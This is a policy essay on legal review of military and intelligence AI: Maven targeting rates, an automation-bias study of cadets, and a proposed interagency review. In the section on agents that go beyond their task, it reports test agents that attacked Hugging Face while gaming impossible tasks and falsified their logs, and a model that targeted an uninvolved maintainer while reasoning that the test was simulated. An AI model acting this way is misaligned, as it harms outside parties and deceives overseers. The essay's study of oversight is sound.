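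A system like Maven, which by CSIS's account was drawing on 179 data sources for American forces in the Middle East in 2024, could rank a convoy as unimportant, so that no analyst looks at the footage. That convoy might be carrying refugees towards a building on the next day's target list. No one would have called a lawyer or notified Congress when the system ranked the convoy, because no one had proposed an operation. Patel concluded that Congress would have to define which AI-assisted decisions or incidents require notice.

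This objection also applies to internal legal review, which likewise waits for someone to bring a question. Review is still possible, because the government already checks some continuous activities at regular intervals, as it does with cyber operations through quarterly briefings to Congress. But such checks can miss the main problem, as happened when the regular renewals of Stellar Wind left its faulty legal reasoning uncorrected.

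### More targets than lawyers can read

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House count, reported by Klare, was more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

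Far fewer people may now handle each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. That fits a report by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000, which Rudaw attributes to the Washington Post. The official's and Rudaw's figures may come from the same source, and 5,000 is the number of targets the system can process, not the number the military attacks.

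The public does not know how long anyone spent checking each target in Iran. Officers reportedly review every target before a strike. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven, and the Pentagon declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor.

If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each target, six lawyers working twelve-hour shifts could cover 400 targets a day. The opening day would have needed about fourteen lawyers, though planners had probably prepared many of those targets in advance. At 5,000 targets a day, the military would need about seventy. A brief legal check of every target was therefore possible at the pace in Iran, but the pace ruled out anything like the 2013 drone procedure, in which officials from eight departments and agencies considered each name. A one-hour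 meeting about each of 400 targets would take 400 hours.

The best-known figure on review time comes from Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from an AI-assisted list of 37,000. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of the system reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. If so, the most important legal decision was where to set that threshold. A commander can set it once for thousands of targets, and a lawyer has time to review it.

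### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A quick human check is useful only if people notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine automation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of this bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 West Point cadets, whom they compared with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from the 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries on which Horowitz and Kahn based *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

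Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they saw ten aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

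The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Across all trials in those rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

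That is encouraging, but the real rate could easily be higher. Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven may see the machine's answer first, because the software draws a yellow box around a possible target in the video. An earlier review of research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate, so a highly accurate system could leave its reviewers less alert to its rare mistakes.

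The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers with little or no experience as officers, and none of them was a lawyer reviewing a strike. Their lower error rate may come from military training, but the experiment cannot prove it. It also didn't test whether people overlook something because a machine failed to flag it, as in the convoy example.

Too little trust can also be dangerous, so a lawyer who overrules an AI system is not necessarily protecting anyone. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

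Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser had been through extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing was good. The experiment didn't test the effect of legal approval, but a lawyer's approval might similarly persuade officers that a system is safe to trust, even if the lawyer examined only whether the law permits its use.

### Agents that go beyond their task

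A lawyer reviewing a cyber operation asks what the target is, how the operators will get in and what they will do once inside. An AI agent may decide some of these things itself after the lawyer has approved the task. Two incidents in July 2026, neither part of a government operation, show how far the result can depart from the assignment.

The first happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of their attempts to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and Cotra work for METR,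 an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The second happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in October that nobody had suffered real-world harm.

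Both tests involved unusual conditions, so the numbers can't be used to predict how often an agent on a government mission would misbehave. AISI had switched off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

A lawyer's approval of a task does not determine what an agent will do to complete it. A legal opinion that allows an agent to enter one foreign server may be correct and still cover only part of what the agent does. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former top lawyer, made a similar point about autonomous systems in an article carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ, saying that commanders need confidence that a system will stay "within the bounds of what the law allows in targeting".

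### Logs, tests and reruns

An AI system can also keep a timestamped record of every prompt, answer and action for the reviewer to examine, whereas a staff attorney's phone call may leave no trace.

Engineers can also measure a system's errors before anyone uses it. They can run a model on thousands of videos similar to the drone footage from Kabul in 2021 and count how often it mistakes water containers for explosives. Nobody could have told a lawyer beforehand how often the drone crew would make that mistake. Engineers can also replay one video many times, changing a single detail, such as whether a child is visible, to see whether the model's answer changes. Investigators could not test the crew this way, because the crew would remember the first strike.

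AISI did something like this after its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and ran it again. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently. Investigators could go further by running experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to find out what caused its behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants to see such experiments.

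Rozenshtein argued on the podcast that a lawyer who cares about legality might therefore prefer an AI system to a human, since engineers can train it more directly and keep improving it. The US government makes a similar argument against a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It says machines may eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, because they do not get tired or want revenge for a friend's death. Deeks finds this argument reasonable, but the speed-limit experiment makes her doubt that anyone could soon be confident that a machine complies with the law of war.

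Each of these advantages has a weakness. There can be too many logs for a person to read, just as there can be too many targets for a person to review. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company later found that the search had missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident. Logs can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though only on a small scale.

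Simulations may also mislead. In AISI's reruns, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people it was targeting were real. So a lawyer can't assume that a model will behave better outside a test just because it appeared to think the test was artificial.

Finally, an agency has to keep the records, which the 2024 guidance on Americans' data did not always require. Without them, an inspector a year later could rerun the model, if the agency still had that version, but wouldn't know what the analyst had asked it.

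## How an interagency review of high-stakes AI could work

Ashley Deeks has proposed two ways to review the government's riskiest uses of AI. In 2023 she outlined a statute, modelled on the law that governs covert action, that would require the president to sign off on each high-risk tool and tell Congress about it. In 2024 she suggested that the National Security Council (NSC) lead a review by several agencies. A president could set up this review without Congress.

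### The covert action law

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions in another country while hiding the American role. The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The president must determine in a written finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether any outsiders will. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute, or approve an action that has already happened. In an emergency the president may decide before the finding is written, as long as someone records the decision at the time and produces the finding within 48 hours. A related section bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until a finding exists.

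The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may report it only to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both parties on the two committees. The president must then give written reasons and, within 180 days, either give all committee members access to the finding or explain again why access is still limited. The president can also skip prior notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define.

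The committees have no veto, as PolicyRisk points out. But they can ask for the legal basis of any covert action, and the president must tell them about significant changes to the action.

The law does not cover spying, traditional military activities or traditional law enforcement, so it misses much of the government's high-risk AI, including software that suggests targets in an acknowledged war.

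### Deeks's two proposals

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a statute for AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life or whose disclosure could foreseeably seriously damage America's diplomatic or military relations. She took both tests almost word for word from the covert action law, where they help decide whether a new step under an existing finding is important enough to report. Her examples of covered tools include those that could start an armed conflict by themselves and those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people.

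To authorise such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". This document would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. It would also state that the tool was necessary to promote national security, that using it would not violate the Constitution or American law, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The president would have to notify certain committees within a short period of signing and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. Unlike the covert action law, Deeks's outline does not require notice before anyone uses the tool.

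Deeks also suggested banning uses of high-risk AI that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion, even unintentionally. The ban would limit the government's use of deepfakes. If presidential approval proved too slow, cabinet-level officials could sign the determinations instead. She expected the statute to lead the executive branch to set up an interagency process for drafting the determinations and checking their legality, as several administrations have done for covert action.

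Deeks made her 2024 proposal in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a set of expert comments on NSM-25. She noted that each agency would apply the rules on high-impact AI by itself, and suggested that an NSC-led interagency process should generally review "high impact" operations, with a high bar for waivers. In a separate Just Security article that year, she argued that the executive should create such a process whether or not Congress acted. Brianna Rosen, another former NSC official, wanted stronger oversight. In the same set of comments, she objected that intelligence agencies would be assessing their own compliance, and noted the lack of a mandatory external oversight board.

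The 2023 proposal covers tools, but a tool such as the Maven targeting system has too many different uses for a single approval to mean much. The 2024 proposal covers operations, and approving each one would overwhelm the lawyers. It would be better to review each particular use, defined as a named system doing a stated job within stated limits. Deeks left most of the procedure open, but the failures of earlier reviews show what rules it would need.

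### What would trigger a review

Directive 3000.09 and President Obama's cyber directive both let the agency that wanted to act judge whether its own proposal needed fuller review. A list of covered uses would leave agencies less discretion. The "high-consequence" category in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) is a possible starting point. It includes cyber operations, intelligence support to lethal targeting, surveillance inside the United States and decision support in time-sensitive operations. However, the bill covers only the Pentagon, and the defense secretary would make the designations.

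The list should describe what a system does, such as putting buildings on a target list or breaking into computers abroad, because an agency would find that harder to deny. It should avoid contested legal terms, which an agency could read as narrowly as presidents have read "hostilities". Deeks's two tests could catch dangerous uses that the list missed. In doubtful cases, the NSC's legal adviser, rather than the agency, would decide whether to hold a review. Agencies would have to register the uses they considered exempt.

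### Who takes part and what they read

Before the boat strikes, someone chose eight lawyers for a "restricted" group, and all eight approved. A fixed membership would make it harder to handpick the reviewers. The group could consist of the general counsel of the agency proposing the use, the State Department's legal adviser, a Justice Department lawyer, the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the NSC's legal adviser as chair. The White House could add people but would have to give a written reason for leaving anyone out.

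The lawyers would also need an engineer who knows the system, someone who will operate it and a tester who had no part in building it. Patrick Philbin had to visit the NSA to learn how Stellar Wind worked. The NSA has an AI Security Center that could supply testers, but the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. For a Pentagon system, the Energy Department's national laboratories would be more independent. They have evaluated AI before and can run classified tests, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

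Horizon reported in June 2026 that Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. If the national security adviser chaired the review, a dispute between the State Department and another agency would go to an official who led one side. The NSC had also lost its full-time legal staff in 2025. The review would need a small permanent staff of its own.

Everyone in the group should be able to read the whole file, including every earlier legal opinion on the subject, which the NSA's lawyers could not do during Stellar Wind. The file would identify the exact version of the model and list the data it uses. It would date each source to help reviewers catch outdated labels like the one on the girls' school in Iran. It would also give error rates from realistic tests, with separate rates for missed targets and false alarms. For an AI agent, the file would list every system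 the agent can reach and explain how an operator can stop the agent.

Agencies should bring in lawyers before this file is complete. Deeks argues in Just Security that lawyers can help decide early whether to use machine learning for a task at all, and which data and parameters to avoid. Changing a design at that stage is much easier than rejecting a finished system.

### The legal questions and the dissents

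The lawyers would ask what authority the agency has, which statutes might forbid the use, and what happens to information about Americans. They would also ask whether the system might use force or intrude on another country's sovereignty, and whether it runs too fast for people to apply the law of war. They should identify the facts each answer depends on, which David Barron's opinion on Anwar al-Awlaki did not do. For example, approval of an AI system could remain valid only while its false alarms stay below one in 200.

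Each lawyer should write down a view, with reasons, before the group meets. Otherwise, pressure for consensus, which lawyers felt in the Obama-era group, could hide doubts or conflicting reasons. The lawyers should also record whether they think a use is lawful on the best reading of the law or only that someone could argue it is lawful, since the official who signs may not know the difference.

Any member could send a disagreement to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). If OLC approved the use anyway, the dissent would stay in the file and reach the decision-maker, as the dissents over Libya reached President Obama. The rules should state that a dissent inside the review does not breach Executive Order 14215.

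Dissenting lawyers also need protection. Several of the lawyers who reportedly doubted the boat strikes had left or were no longer included in the discussions by the time the group approved the strikes. Congress already forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with judge advocates' legal advice and could extend that rule to the civilian lawyers in the review. It could also require the White House to tell the committees within a few days if it removed or excluded a member while a case was open, and to explain why. Dissenters should be able to take the file to an inspector general with the right clearance.

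These protections would help career lawyers most. A general counsel is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss, and a law preventing this would face a serious constitutional challenge. A duty to report the dismissal would be easier to defend. The comments in Just Security credited NSM-25 with recognising that whistleblower protections matter for AI, but NSPM-11 does not mention them.

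### Deadlines, signatures and waivers

The review would need deadlines to avoid the delays that critics blamed on President Obama's cyber directive. The group might have ten working days to review a new use and two for an urgent one. If it missed the deadline, the case would go to the Deputies Committee and the use would remain unapproved. In an emergency, the responsible official could act at once, record the reasons at the time and send the group a full file within 48 hours, as with covert action. Emergency approval would lapse after a week. OLC's opinion on the boat strikes came three days after the first attack. Under these rules, the military could not have begun a planned campaign before the legal review was finished.

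The president would have to sign the approval for any system that could start an armed conflict or kill people whom no human had selected. For other covered uses, the head of the agency would sign if the group agreed; otherwise the president would decide. The 2013 drone guidance divided decisions similarly. Signatures matter because nobody was held accountable for the Kabul strike, and an official who has signed a statement about a system's error rate cannot easily blame the software later.

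Waivers should be harder to get than under the 2024 Framework or Directive 3000.09. Only the agency's head could grant one, for no more than 90 days and after hearing from the lawyers' group. Nobody could waive the legal review or the requirement to keep logs. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests that Congress should also be told when a waiver of Directive 3000.09 lasts longer than expected. Without that rule, a waiver from an earlier year might never appear in the annual reports.

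Approval would lapse when the agency changed the model, gave it an important new source of data or used it for a different job. Testers would then rerun the original tests. If the results stayed within the approved limits, one lawyer could renew the approval in a day or two. Otherwise, the whole group would meet again. Every approval would also expire after a year, and to renew it the lawyers would have to re-examine the law as well as the facts, unlike in the early renewals of Stellar Wind.

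### Reports and audits

Notices of a new use should go to the intelligence committees as well as the armed services committees, because existing notices on military cyber operations go only to the defence committees. The committees would learn of the use before it began, or within 48 hours in an emergency, and could ask for the legal analysis, as the intelligence committees already can for covert actions.

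Patel doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to assess such information, and asks whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand a system. Demonstrations by the testers would help. Just Security also published Deeks's suggestion of a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, which could build expertise that existing committees lack.

A notice about one operation does not suit a system that runs all day, so the agency could instead report every quarter on how many actions the system took, how many a person checked, and how many broke the rules. It could report serious incidents immediately. The public could see yearly totals and any important new legal interpretation, with classified details removed. Patel notes that Congress already requires a declassification review of the surveillance court's significant opinions.

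Auditors from outside the agency would examine a random sample of approved uses, along with some the agency had called exempt and some the lawyers had rejected. They would do this without waiting for a scandal, unlike the investigators of Stellar Wind. Patel favours an independent board inside the executive branch with access to classified information, similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Inspectors general have more experience investigating individual agencies. Either the board or the inspectors general could do the audits if they had enough staff and chose the sample themselves.

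### An invented example: 400 operations a week

Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to find and take offline servers that criminals use to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The agent proposes 400 disruptions a week. The example and all its figures are invented.

If a lawyer needs two hours to review each disruption, reviewing all 400 in a week takes 800 hours, the full-time work of 20 lawyers. One lawyer can review a random sample of 5 per cent, or 20 disruptions, in a 40-hour week.

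Now suppose that each disruption has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the agent's legal authority, perhaps because the server belongs to a foreign government. That would mean about eight violations a week. The chance that all 20 sampled disruptions are within authority is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 per cent, so one week's sample has only a 33 per cent chance of including a violation. After four weeks the lawyer has checked 80 disruptions and the chance has risen to 80 per cent, but by then about 32 violations have probably taken place.

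Even if the lawyer found no violations in a month's sample of 80 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7 per cent, or about 15 violations a week. These figures assume that the lawyer recognises every violation in the sample.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one disruption in 1,000 shut down a hospital's computers, such a shutdown would happen about every two and a half weeks. Four weeks of samples would have only an 8 per cent chance of including one.

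The lawyers should therefore do most of their work before the agent starts. They could approve a category of disruptions, such as taking ransomware servers offline for up to three days, without destroying any data, in countries that have consented. The agent would have no permission to act against hospitals, government networks or servers whose owner it could not identify, and would refer those cases to a person. Reviewing ten such cases a week would take another 20 hours, so one full-time and one half-time lawyer could handle both jobs.

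The random sample would then test whether the agent was staying inside its category and sending the right cases to a person. Because one bad update could cause many violations, the lawyers should check far more cases after every change of model. Reviewing the first 100 would take five lawyers a week. If 2 per cent of cases involved a violation, those 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. The logs should come from a system the agent cannot edit, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. If a lawyer found a violation, the agency would suspend the category until it knew the cause.

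### Where the review could have gone in 2024

Section 4.2(e) of NSM-25 called for the AI Framework and a process to waive its safeguards, so Deeks directed her 2024 proposal at the Framework. It could have required agencies to send each high-impact use to the interagency lawyers' group and get the group's advice before granting a waiver. The Deputies Committee could have added these requirements without a new presidential memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, wrote in Just Security that a separate Framework had the advantage of being easier to update. But the review would have ended when President Trump rescinded the Framework in June 2026.

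### Routes open now

The nearest equivalent to such a review today is the governance policy required by section 3(c) of NSPM-11. The review could be part of the original policy or added by amendment. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it, and an interagency review would fill that gap. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems issue the policy jointly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the committee's structure as part of a cybersecurity policy, so the committee's members may need help from lawyers who know the law of war and surveillance law.

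A policy under section 3(c) could bind agencies but not the president, who could change or rescind it at any time. NSPM-11 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, according to the closing provisions of the White House text.

The defense secretary could instead add the review to Directive 3000.09. The review would then apply only to the Pentagon, and it would not cover the ransomware agent because the directive currently excludes cyber tools. The secretary could invite lawyers from the State and Justice Departments but could not order them to attend. A later secretary could cancel the arrangement, though the law would require a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days.

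Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which Basumallik and colleagues describe in detail, offers a less obvious route. It orders a Pentagon team to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of each use. The team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and could build legal review by several agencies into the approval process. However, the act leaves important terms undefined and requires assessments only of major systems, which it defines as having at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 40 users might not be assessed. The president cannot abolish the process by memorandum, but the Pentagon has wide discretion over what the process contains.

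Only a new statute could require the president to sign a determination and notify Congress. A president might still read the statute narrowly or claim that the commander in chief can ignore it, as the Bush administration did with the surveillance statute. Courts would seldom hear a case. A ban on spending without a signed determination would be harder to evade, because every official who had to pay for the system would have a reason to ask for the determination. Congress could also require the determination to record any objections the lawyers raised, though it could not make a president agree with them.

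### Pending bills and the next Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also help auditors by requiring systems to record how they selected targets and by creating a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

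The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but it calls for procedures to identify the person who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force involving AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues. By their account and Liang's, neither version brings in lawyers from outside the Pentagon.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It counts the intelligence and armed services committees among the relevant committees, both of which a wider review would need. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. That bill concerns oversight of frontier models themselves, not the legality of operations that use them.

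Unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats sponsored most of the military AI bills and will then control both chambers. They also have some Republican support, since the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the language on autonomous weapons. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. No public plan for the new Congress seems to include an interagency legal review like the one Deeks proposed.

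### Delay, rubber stamps, leaks and control

Military officers could fairly object that even ten days is a long time in a war. Approval by category largely meets this objection, because the lawyers would finish before the fighting started and later actions would not each require a meeting. New uses would still have to wait, and a model update mid-campaign could interrupt an approval. The agency could keep using the old version while the new one was tested, if the supplier still supported it. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, and it could do the same with the rules for this review.

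A committee of busy lawyers might also approve everything. Auditors could test for this by adding invented files to the queue, each with a serious error such as an outdated map or a missing statute, and counting how many the committee caught. Airport security managers similarly send fake weapons through the scanners. Unlike approval rates alone, the results would show whether the lawyers read the files. But the tests would detect carelessness more easily than loyalty to the president. If a president chose senior lawyers who shared an extreme view of presidential power, they could spot every planted error and still approve an illegal operation.

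More readers also make leaks more likely. The group could stay small, with perhaps a dozen people seeing a typical file, and the most sensitive details, such as the identity of a spy who provided access to a network, could go only to those who needed them. Restricting access further would risk repeating the mistakes of Stellar Wind. Congress could also specify that sharing an opinion within the review does not weaken the government's claim of privilege, which became an issue in the lawsuit over the boat strikes. But this would make it harder for the public to obtain the opinion later.

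The president could still overrule every lawyer in the group, but would have to do so in writing and tell Congress. This addresses the objection that voters elected the president and not the lawyers. Presidents have worked under similar signature, spending and notice rules for covert action since 1991. Such rules intrude much less on presidential control than a statute that dictated battlefield tactics, which would raise a serious constitutional problem.
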